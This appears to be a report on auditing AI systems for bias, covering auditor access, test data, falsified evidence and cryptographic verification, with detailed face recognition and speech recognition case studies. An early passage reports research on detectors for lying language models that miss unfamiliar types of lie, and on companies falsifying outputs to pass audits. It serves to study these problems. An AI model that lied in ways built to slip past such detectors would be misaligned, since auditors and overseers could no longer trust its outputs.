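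With predictions alone, the detector stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. A "yes" looks the same whether or not it belongs to the input the auditor sent. On average across the amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score added 0.08, and access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, though this includes detectors trained on a single query per classifier, which did little better than chance. Gains from extra queries levelled off at around 100.

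Detection also depends on how carefully someone falsifies the answers. In an earlier version of the test, the false answers tended to have scores close to the cut-off, and a detector with access to the scores caught nearly all of them. The researchers then matched the confidence of the false answers to that of the true ones, which made detection much harder. A company could in principle falsify the internal values too, although that is harder than changing a yes to a no.

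A third experiment tested lie detectors on four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on new types. An auditor who trains a detector on known types of lie may therefore miss an unfamiliar one.

An auditor cannot use the fairness experiment to work out how many queries a commercial product needs. A real hiring tool may process whole CVs or interview videos, and it usually does not take race or sex as an input. Its vendor may also change it during the audit. The researchers trained the estimator on more than a thousand classifiers whose true gaps they knew, while an auditor usually has one product with an unknown gap. The general conclusion about access is more reliable than the figures, because a selection rate is an average of outputs regardless of the model's size.

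### Whether black-box access is enough

Most of the argument in the paper by Casper and colleagues concerns other questions, although the paper's title seems to contradict this conclusion. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so queries can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. Outputs also do not show whether a problem came from the model itself or from another component, such as a filter placed after it. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased.

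Much of the evidence for giving auditors more than a model's outputs comes from attempts to make models misbehave, where a single bad output counts as a failure. A selection-rate gap is averaged over many people, so one strange result barely changes it. An auditor can measure the gap among typical applicants with genuine outputs and a large sample. An auditor who wants to know what causes the gap, or whether the tool fails badly for a few unusual applicants, has good reason to ask for more access.

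The two papers agree most clearly that developers can manipulate audits. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs without fixing the model. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, false predictions could not be detected from the predictions alone. Both papers also treat the auditor's access as essential to judging an audit. A finding of no disparity is weaker evidence from an auditor who saw 50 outputs than from one who also had the scores, logs and training records.

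Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit but not always sufficient. Unlike a review of documents or training data, black-box testing examines the finished model. The same test can also work on several vendors' products, which makes them easier to compare. The results are guaranteed to match the system's real behaviour only if the auditor's queries reach the deployed system and the company returns the system's real answers, so Cen and Alur go too far in treating that match as certain.

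Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could bargain over these resources, for example by accepting more data when a company will not open its model. That trade makes sense for measuring a gap, but it does not protect against falsified answers, since extra queries were useless when the auditor saw only predictions. An auditor who suspects manipulation should insist on seeing scores and internal values, or find a way to query the product without the company's knowledge.

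### Historical data or test data

Historical data come from people who used the tool or were subject to it. Test data are cases that the auditor collects or generates. New York's rules require historical data unless there are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rules do not define. An auditor who uses test data must explain why and describe how they obtained it. This leaves auditors a wide choice of methods, and some published audits have used randomly generated scores.

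The choice of data can change the result even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a tool advances 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, regardless of sex. The auditor builds a test set in which half the men and half the women have experience. The tool advances 40% of each, for an impact ratio of 1.0. In the employer's historical data, however, 75% of the male applicants and 25% of the female applicants have experience. The tool advances 50% of these men and 30% of these women, for a ratio of 0.6. An employer should want both results, because the first shows that the tool treats equally experienced men and women alike, and the second shows that it advances a smaller share of the women who actually apply.

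Auditors who create or collect their own test data can include groups missing from the client's records, and as many people from small groups as they like. But invented CVs may be tidier than real ones, and volunteers who record their voices for a speech test may not resemble the customers who ring a bank.

Few applicants who submitted their records to get a job expected an outside auditor to read them. In the EU, regulators who handle personal data must limit themselves to what is necessary and proportionate. The auditor can instead test with volunteers who give explicit consent, or with fictitious applicants, for whom no consent is needed. Real records may still be the only evidence of what happened, in which case the client can remove names and let the auditor analyse the records on the client's system.

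Many historical records also lack the person's race or sex. New York's rules do not let auditors infer either from names or other details, so an employer with 100,000 applications may still have too few with this information to audit. The rules may be looser for test data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports that the city's regulators indicated, in a public question-and-answer session and later exchanges, that inferred labels might be acceptable in test data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements and reliability among their main difficulties in building software for these audits at Eticas.

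The auditor also needs to know which version of the product the data describe. If the vendor updated its model twice during the year, a single selection rate for that year combines results from three versions. Test data describe one version, but the vendor may have connected the auditor to a demonstration copy, or to one with different settings from the client's. An auditor with access to both the logs and the test copy can run a sample of old applications through the copy and compare the results. A mismatch could have an innocent explanation, such as a recent update, but the auditor needs to identify the cause before applying the test results to the client's product.

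### Selective and falsified evidence

A company that supplies its own records can improve its results by leaving some out. Suppose a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If 20 of the rejected women are missing from the file, the women's rate becomes 40 out of 80, and the impact ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.0. An analyst could produce the same result unintentionally by removing incomplete applications, if the tool had rejected those applicants and most of them were women. The auditor can guard against omissions by extracting the records directly and checking that the totals match another source, such as the employer's count of applications received.

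A company that knows about an audit in advance can also change its model or its answers to look fairer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify online platforms before an audit, which gives the platforms time to do this. The paper proposes that the auditor keep a private set of cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to make its selection rates look equal will have to get some of these cases wrong, and the extra errors can reveal the manipulation. This limits how much unfairness the company can hide, provided it does not know which cases the auditor holds. Auditors can also send queries through ordinary customer accounts, without notice, and compare the answers with those from the official test.

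Even an honest test does not prevent the company from changing the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much worse the gap could become if the company had to keep only the audited answers the same. Let N be the number of people whose results the company could change to widen the gap, B the number of cases the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. In the worst case, the gap can grow by at least

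(N − B) / s.

If the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The company could widen it by accepting the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 400 accepted women, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the gap can still grow by (900 − 100)/1,000, or 80 percentage points, to 90.

No sensible employer would do this, and the formula assumes a company that can build a model to give any pattern of answers. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases in experiments with ordinary models on student, credit and criminal-justice data. Checking more cases reduced the increases but did not eliminate them. Choosing cases close to the model's cut-off worked better than choosing at random, because those decisions are the easiest to change. The auditor can also return later and test new cases, which the company cannot have prepared for.

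### Proving which model was tested

Cryptography can detect whether a company has swapped the audited model for another, without revealing the model. Before the audit, the company publishes a "commitment", a short code calculated from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the company cannot later match it to a different one. The company can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the auditor that the committed model gave certain answers while keeping the model secret. Customers can demand similar proofs that their own decisions came from the same model.

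These proofs used to be impractically slow. *FairProof* (2024) describes an early system that proves how fairly a model treats an individual case. According to Franzese and colleagues, that system took about four minutes per query for a model with only 130 adjustable numbers, far fewer than almost any commercial product has. Their system, OATH, measures gaps between groups instead. It answers a customer in about a quarter of a second. Most of the checking happens later, when the auditor verifies a sample of past answers. For a model with 42.5 million adjustable numbers, this later check took under ten seconds per query.

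Secure hardware is another option. For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs the audit in a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. The company loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test data, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware then signs a result that identifies the exact model, test and data, though everyone must still trust the hardware's maker. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 for the same model on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers expect newer hardware to cut the extra cost to about five times the normal price.

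Proving which model the auditor tested does not prove that the model is fair to people outside the test. *FairZK* (2025) acknowledges that a result proved on one dataset may not hold for others. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that if a company knows the audit data in advance, it can pass with a model that behaves very differently on new cases, even if the cryptography works perfectly. They conclude that auditors need fresh data, independent of both the model and its training data.

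OATH avoids part of this problem by checking the answers given to real customers, but it requires data on which group each customer belongs to. Many employers do not have this data for their applicants, and cryptography cannot supply it.

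## Testing image recognition

An auditor of face recognition software can ask volunteers for their race and sex along with their photographs, instead of relying on a client's incomplete records.

*Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, is the model for most bias tests of face software. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by skin type and sex. They then ran them through three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A later re-test found that the companies had reduced their errors. The study also prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start publishing demographic results for face matching in 2019, according to an article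 in the trade publication Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Defining the task

Face analysis guesses a trait, such as someone's sex, without identifying the person. Face matching compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. One-to-one matching compares two photographs, such as a new photograph of a traveller and the one in their passport, while one-to-many matching searches a whole database for a face. A product can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so the auditor has to test the one the client uses.

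Matching software can make two kinds of mistake. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photographs of the same person. For database searches, the main measure of false matches is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches with no true match in the database that still return a candidate. The effect of each mistake depends on how the client uses the product:

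| Use | False match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding a plane | The wrong person may board | A passenger has to show documents |
| Searching police photographs after a crime | Someone in the database becomes a possible suspect | Police lose a lead |
| Checking a person an officer has stopped | The officer takes that person for somebody else | The officer finds no record |
| Scanning a crowd for people on a watchlist | Police may stop a passer-by | A wanted person walks past |

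### Assembling the images

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a carefully built test set. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested software from the German company Cognitec for the Home Office. It used photographs of 401 people, all of whom had agreed to this use of their images. They were actors and extras from agencies and teenage volunteers from the Police Cadets, and included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men.

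The 401 people posed for police-style portraits and less controlled pictures, including selfies, which produced 3,914 images in total. The laboratory put one portrait of each person into a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups. It then searched for the 401 people using their other 3,513 photographs. To measure false matches, it ran all 3,914 photographs against a database without the person's own portrait, so any candidate returned was wrong.

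The photographs must be of similar quality for every group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches increase when photographs of dark-skinned people are underexposed or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people. If an auditor photographs one group in a studio and another in the street, the results will partly reflect differences in lighting.

Even in a well-run test, the results for different groups can depend on who attends on which day. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past police cameras on five days in London and Cardiff. The software recognised 84% of them on the worst day and 93% on the best. More Black volunteers attended on the best day than on any other, which affected the comparison between ethnic groups.

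The make-up of the database matters too, because a search has more chances of a false match if the database holds more people who resemble the person in the photograph. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. The expected number of false matches per search is then

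women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008.

A woman's search is about 25 times as likely as a man's to return a false match. The underlying error rate is 100 times as high for women, but the database contains fewer women than men. With equal numbers of each, a woman's search would be 100 times as likely to return a false match. Auditors should use a balanced database to compare products, and a database with the client's own mix of women and men to predict results at a particular client.

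### Skin tone or ethnicity

*Gender Shades* sorted faces by skin type. The National Physical Laboratory asked people to describe their own ethnicity. NIST has no detailed ethnicity data for its main demographic test, so it uses country of birth and picks countries with little recent migration between continents.

Skin tone is a better label than ethnicity if the auditor suspects a problem with lighting or exposure. It also means much the same in different countries, whereas "Asian" usually suggests South Asia in a British police record and often East Asia in the United States. But two people with the same skin tone can have very different features, and false matches mostly come from similar features. Ethnicity is closer to what discrimination law protects, and people can state it themselves, so the auditor doesn't have to judge their appearance.

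Country of birth is a convenient label for an agency with millions of visa photographs, but it would be a poor one for a British or American client's customers. An auditor who recruits volunteers can record both skin tone and self-described ethnicity instead of choosing between them. This takes little extra work and makes the results easier to compare with those of other audits.

### How the threshold changes the result

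Matching software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The client sets a threshold, and the software returns only candidates whose scores meet it. With a higher threshold, the software returns fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

Changing the threshold can create or remove a disparity, even if the software stays the same. Suppose that none of the people being searched for are in the database, so every match is false. In each search, the highest-scoring face scores between 0.60 and 0.78 for one group and between 0.70 and 0.88 for another. At a threshold of 0.90, neither group has any false matches. At 0.80, only the second group does. At 0.50, every search in both groups returns a false match, so the rates are equal again, at 100%.

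The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the faces of the 535 members of Congress, and got false matches for 28 of them. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches (11 of 28). The Security Industry Association objects in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) that the ACLU used a confidence threshold of only 80%, which returns more weak matches for a person to review than a higher one would.

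The objection is reasonable for the total of 28 false matches, but a low threshold does not by itself explain why about 10% of the members of colour had a false match, compared with 4% of the others. The ACLU's result cannot show whether this disparity would have disappeared at a higher threshold. An auditor can avoid this argument by reporting results for a range of thresholds, including the product's default and the one the client uses.

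Clients usually can't solve the problem by setting a separate threshold for each group, because the person in the photograph is unidentified. NIST instead advises them to choose a threshold that limits false matches for the group with the highest rate.

### The Cognitec results

British police use Cognitec's software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the 2020 version that the police were using. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but a search without a threshold always returns candidates, even when the right person is not in the database.

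With a threshold, large differences appeared:

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

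At a threshold of 0.80, about 0.4 of every 1,000 searches with no true match would return a false candidate if the photographs showed white people, compared with 40 if they showed Asian people and 55 if they showed Black people. The figure for Black people combines very different rates for women (99 per 1,000) and men (4 per 1,000). Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (53 per 1,000) than for women (30 per 1,000), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

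The figure for Black women is fairly imprecise because it comes from 60 people. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Each woman supplied around ten photographs, but pictures of the same face tend to cause the same mistakes, so adding more people would have improved the estimate more than adding more pictures.

Ratios are even less stable. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people, but the white figure appears to come from a single search. One more false match in the white group would have roughly halved the ratio. At 0.70, the ratio was only 4.4, although the gap between the two rates had grown from about 5 percentage points to 39. An auditor who reported only the ratio would make the lower threshold look fairer, even though it produced far more false matches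 for both groups.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a disparity in missed matches. The software found 99.0% of Asian men but only 83.0% of Black men. In a police search, a missed match mostly means the police lose a lead. If an office used the same setting to control its doors and got the same results, it would turn away 17% of the Black men and 1% of the Asian men who had a right to enter.

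Neither the laboratory nor the Home Office gives the threshold that police used, although the rate of false matches for Black women depends heavily on it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the police setting finds over 99% of true matches, and describes the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, any threshold of 0.80 or lower would fit that description. At 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns a false candidate, and at 0.70 about seven in ten do.

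Even with the threshold, multiplying these rates by the 25,000 searches that police run each month would not reliably give the number of false matches, because some of those searches have a true match and the real database is about 100 times the size of the test one. With many products, a larger database produces more false matches, though some developers design their software to keep the rate steady.

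These searches put people already in the database at risk, because any false candidate is one of them. The laboratory estimated the sex and ethnicity of the false candidates if the people in the search photographs had the same mix as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, although they make up about 1% of arrests. White men would be 29% of the candidates, compared with 69% of arrests. The estimate probably exaggerates the risk to Black women, because the test database held as many Black women as white men.

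### The Idemia results

The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), the same photographs produced no errors at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. Every true match scored at least 3,981, and no wrong face scored more than 3,051. (Each developer uses its own scale, so these numbers have no relation to Cognitec's.)

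Outside that range, group differences reappeared. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the software found 98.3% of Asian men but 90.2% of Black women. To compare the two products fairly, one should choose settings with similar overall false positive rates. Cognitec's rate was 2.7% at 0.80, and Idemia's was 2.0% at 2,212:

| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
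| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's errors were much more evenly spread, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at this setting. Because the photographs and database were nearly identical, these are among the few bias tests that can be compared directly.

The perfect score deserves more caution. The laboratory identified the error-free range from the same photographs it used to measure the errors, so the range may not be error-free for new photographs. Even if none of 60 Black women tested has a false match, the true share of Black women who would have one could be as high as about 5%. Blurred images or a larger database could also bring the scores of right and wrong faces closer together. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to monitor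 the new service in use and to base its settings on this test and other evidence.

### Live recognition

In the Corsight test, the volunteers made nearly 4,000 walks past the cameras while the software compared them with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 50, the software produced 21 false alerts. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. At 55, a setting some police deployments have used, it produced seven false alerts involving three volunteers. The rate was 0.83% for Black women and still zero for white people, but the differences were no longer significant.

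The National Physical Laboratory considers the software equitable at a threshold of 55. That conclusion follows from its criteria, but seven alerts are too few to show that the groups have equal rates. A threshold that produces almost no errors leaves an auditor too little evidence to compare the groups.

The laboratory's other criterion, the practical effect on people, is more useful here than whether the difference is significant, because it shows the risk to the worst-affected group. British police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people in most deployments. With a more realistic watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expects about a tenth as many false alerts. For Black women, that means about 1 in 1,200 at a threshold of 55, which just meets the guidance, and 1 in 375 at 50, which does not. These estimates are also uncertain.

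### NIST's demographic results

NIST tests many more products than any single audit could. Its first demographic study, in 2019, covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. Its current one-to-many test searches for people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe in a database of about 350,000 people.

In its December 2025 explanation of the results, NIST reports that the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some groups than others. The differences are much larger for false matches than for missed ones. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young, with some exceptions. Earlier NIST results included Chinese algorithms that made more false matches among Europeans, which suggests that the training data is part of the cause.

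The gap in false positive rates between demographic groups varies widely by product. NIST gives an example in which one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for East European women. If the threshold is set to produce 2 false positives in 1,000 searches for East European women, that algorithm produces about 400 in 1,000 for East Asian women. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times the rate for East European women.

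Some of the 200-fold difference arises because the database holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. Dividing by 3.4 leaves a difference of about 60-fold. The same correction increases the difference for West African women, who are a small group in the database. In one NIST example, it raises their rate from 19 to about 50 times that of East European women.

Age can affect false match rates as much as region does. In one-to-one tests of an algorithm from Innovatrics, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

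NIST also publishes summary measures, including the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product.) This measure, which an international standard now requires, has some of the same weaknesses as a simple ratio. For the six combinations of sex and ethnicity in the Cognitec test, it improves from about 4.5 at a threshold of 0.75 to 2.6 at 0.70, while the false positive rate for Black women rises from 38.5% to 71.6%. At 0.80, white men had no false positives, so the geometric mean is zero and the measure is undefined. A client should read the measure alongside the error rates.

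A client's own system still needs an audit even if its developer ranks well with NIST. Developers submit prototypes, and a client may be running an older version. When the laboratory tested Cognitec version 5.5 for the Home Office, the company was already selling version 5.9. Overall rankings can also hide differences between groups. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in NIST's one-to-many test, but a buyer concerned about bias should look up the separate results for each group.

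### Age estimation

Websites and shops use age estimation software to decide who can see adult material or buy alcohol. Testing it is fairly simple because the auditor needs only photographs of people whose ages are known. In 2024 NIST found that the average error on a common set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 in a decade. Errors were almost always larger for female faces and varied with region of birth and image quality.

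Average error is a poor measure of fairness because it ignores the direction of the mistakes. Suppose a website uses age-estimation software to admit anyone who looks 18 or over, and the software estimates every 16-year-old girl to be 19 and every 16-year-old boy to be 13. The average error is three years for both, but the website admits all of the girls and none of the boys.

NIST therefore also measures mistakes at an age cut-off. Its "Challenge 25" test is modelled on shops that ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. A false positive is an under-age person whom the software judges to be 25 or over. In the first results, reported in Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*, the lowest false positive rate was 4.7%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that it was 1.7%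 by May 2026 and that demographic differences were also shrinking among the newest algorithms.

The opposite mistake, judging an adult too young, can affect a different group. An algorithm from Entrust misjudged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men this way, although both rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded. A shop using this software would ask more men than women for identification they should not need. An auditor should report both mistakes by sex, region and age, particularly for people close to the legal limit.

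### Laboratory or field images

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that standard tests use databases that are too small and images that are too clean, whereas street cameras capture blurred, badly lit and partly hidden faces. They also point out that the National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, although live recognition has led police to stop schoolchildren.

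NIST reports that false-match disparities appear even with high-quality portraits, so an auditor can find them without using poor photographs. Poor images may make these disparities larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm. NIST also acknowledges that poor images increase missed matches, which can affect some groups more than others.

Clean portraits can show that a product confuses some groups more than others, but they are not enough to predict how often it will do so with doorbell footage. Real police searches provide realistic images, but often nobody knows for certain who is in them, so the auditor cannot count the errors. Filming volunteers as they walk past real cameras is a good compromise, although the Corsight test took place on bright, sunny days and its organisers asked people not to look down at their phones. The results might have been different on a winter evening.

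### Whether human review removes the disparity

Before British police act on the software's results, a trained operator checks the candidates and an investigating officer reviews any match. The Home Office relies on these checks, which the National Physical Laboratory did not test, to protect people from the bias.

Human review can greatly reduce the number of innocent people who come under suspicion without making the risk more equal between groups. If reviewers reject 90% of false candidates in every group, the ratio between the groups stays the same. In 1,000 searches at Cognitec's 0.80 threshold, the number that still have a false candidate after review would fall from 55 to about 5.5 for Black people and from 0.4 to 0.04 for white people. To remove the disparity, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false candidates from the groups whose members the software misidentifies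 most often.

Policing Insight defends facial recognition partly by arguing that people make far more mistakes than algorithms at the same kind of task. If so, people are a weak safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes, especially since the software has already selected the faces that look most alike.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Review failed in each of the nine cases, but they cannot establish how often it fails overall. DIGIT reports that police and crime commissioners in Britain said there was no evidence that the Cognitec bias had harmed anyone in an individual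 case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

An auditor can test the human reviewers in much the same way as the software. The auditor would mix candidate lists for people whose identities it knows, including many lists with no true match, into the normal work of the client's staff so that they do not take special care. It would count the false candidates the staff accept and the true matches they reject, by group. Without such a test, the auditor can report the software's disparity but has no basis for claiming that human review removes it.

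## Testing speech recognition

Speech recognition software turns speech into text for uses such as captions, medical dictation and voice assistants. Unlike a face match, which is either right or wrong, a transcript can be mostly right, so an auditor has to count its mistakes.

### Word error rate

The auditor compares the software's transcript with an accurate one, the reference transcript, and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and added words (insertions, I). If the reference has N words, the word error rate is

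(S + D + I) / N.

If someone speaks 100 words and the software gets 12 wrong, misses 5 and adds 2, the word error rate is (12 + 5 + 2)/100, or 19%. The rate can exceed 100% because the software can add any number of words.

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating an error rate for each speaker and then averaging the speakers in each group. Otherwise, a few talkative people can determine the result. Suppose nine women speak 100 words each with an error rate of 10%, and a tenth speaks 1,100 words with a rate of 50%. The group's rate is 32% if the auditor pools all the words but 14% if each woman counts equally. Herron and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a ten-point gap reliably. As with photographs, adding people helps more than adding recordings of the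 same people.

### Choosing the recordings

An auditor can recruit speakers or license an existing collection of recordings. Recruited speakers should state their own accent, first language, ethnicity, sex, age and any speech impairment. Herron and colleagues warn that broad labels such as "Asian" can hide differences.

If everyone reads the same text, differences in wording cannot explain a gap. In the Speech Accent Archive, for example, every speaker reads the same short passage about a shopping list. But reading leaves out dialect grammar, hesitations and false starts. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent systems had accent gaps of about 10 percentage points on simple scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech. An auditor can ask each person to read a passage and then do the client's real task, such as reporting a lost bank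 card.

Existing collections of recordings are cheaper than new ones, but the vendor may have trained its software on them. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at the voice-AI company Hume AI silenced some of the names and numbers in public recordings and tested 11 models on them. Some models still wrote the missing words. Most of the 11 showed signs, in at least one of the team's checks, of having been tuned to public tests. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) therefore uses new recordings, with ten hours of speech for each of six English accents, including Indian, Scottish and Singaporean. These recordings will lose their advantage if developers start training on them.

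### Preparing the transcripts

People who are fluent in the speakers' dialect should write the reference transcripts. The auditor then normalises these and the software's transcripts so that differences in formatting do not count as errors. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) converted numerals to words, removed punctuation and fillers such as "um", and changed "gonna" to "going to". It also changed "aks" to "ask", because the software never used the spelling "aks".

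The reference transcript, against which the software is scored, should keep the speaker's grammar, so that software that changes the grammar is marked wrong. For example, a speaker of African American English may say "he a pastor". If the transcriber changes this to "he's a pastor" in the reference, software that writes exactly what the person said is marked wrong on one word in three.

Repeated words raise a similar problem for people who stutter. Suppose someone says "I I I want to pay my bill" and the software writes "I want to pay my bill". The error rate is 2/8, or 25%, against a word-for-word reference, and zero against one that omits the repetitions. The first rate is more relevant to a transcript of a police interview, and the second to a bank's telephone system. The choice of reference can matter a lot. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic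 speech recognition* (2026), the software correctly transcribed only 30–56% of disfluencies such as broken-off words.

### The Koenecke study

Koenecke and colleagues set the pattern for later tests. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut the interviews into excerpts of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups by speaker age, speaker sex and excerpt length, which left 2,141 excerpts per group.

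The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's software did best, with rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is considered unusable, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers were unusable, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

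To find the cause, the researchers compared 206 short, identically worded phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The average error rate across the five products was still about twice as high for Black speakers, at about 19% compared with 10% for white speakers. Publicly available language models also predicted the Black speakers' words more easily on average, so unusual wording is an unlikely explanation. The researchers concluded that the software had trouble mainly with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because its developers had trained it on too few recordings of Black speakers.

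The study did not match speakers by region. The white speakers all lived in California, and the Black speakers lived in North Carolina, Washington, DC, and Rochester, New York. In Rochester, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester speakers also used the fewest features of African American English. An auditor who recruited Black speakers only in Rochester might therefore have found almost no gap.

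*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, found that the five companies had not disclosed this risk before or after the study.

### Accounting for noise, topic and speaking rate

Background noise can affect error rates more than accent does. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of live dictation software, a television in the room raised the word error rate by less than 3 percentage points for Zoom's product and by 40 for Deepgram's. Speaking rate and recording length also affect error rates. *Voice of India* (2026) reports that one model's error rate was about 25% at moderate speeds and 27.5% for both slow and very fast speech. Amazon's software had an error rate of 10.5% on recordings longer than five seconds and 18.7% on those under two seconds.

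The topic of the speech can also put one group at a disadvantage. The products in the Koenecke study regularly transcribed "Humboldt", the county where many of the white speakers lived, as "humble" or "humbled". The researchers repeated the analysis without excerpts that mentioned hard-to-spell place names, and the results hardly changed.

Suppose a product has an error rate of 10% on headsets and 20% on mobile phones, whatever the speaker's accent. If 80% of one group and 20% of another use headsets, their average rates are 12% and 18%. An auditor can remove this six-point gap by matching people who use the same device. When there are too many factors to match, a regression can estimate their effects together:

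error rate = a + b × group + c × noise + d × speaking rate + …

Here "group" is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so b is the estimated gap between speakers who are otherwise alike. The model should also include a separate term for each speaker to account for repeated recordings of the same person.

Herron and colleagues show how much adjusting for other speaker characteristics can change the measured gaps in error rates, using Fair-Speech, a collection of smart-speaker commands from 593 people. Before adjustment, the error rate was about twice as high for men as for women, but the men were also much more likely to be Black. When the researchers compared groups alike in every other recorded respect, the gaps by sex and age disappeared, but the gap between Black and white speakers remained.

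*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sex gap in Fair-Speech and attributed it to differences between men's and women's voices. Herron and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, especially since Ginjala and colleagues found little or no sex gap in Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud.

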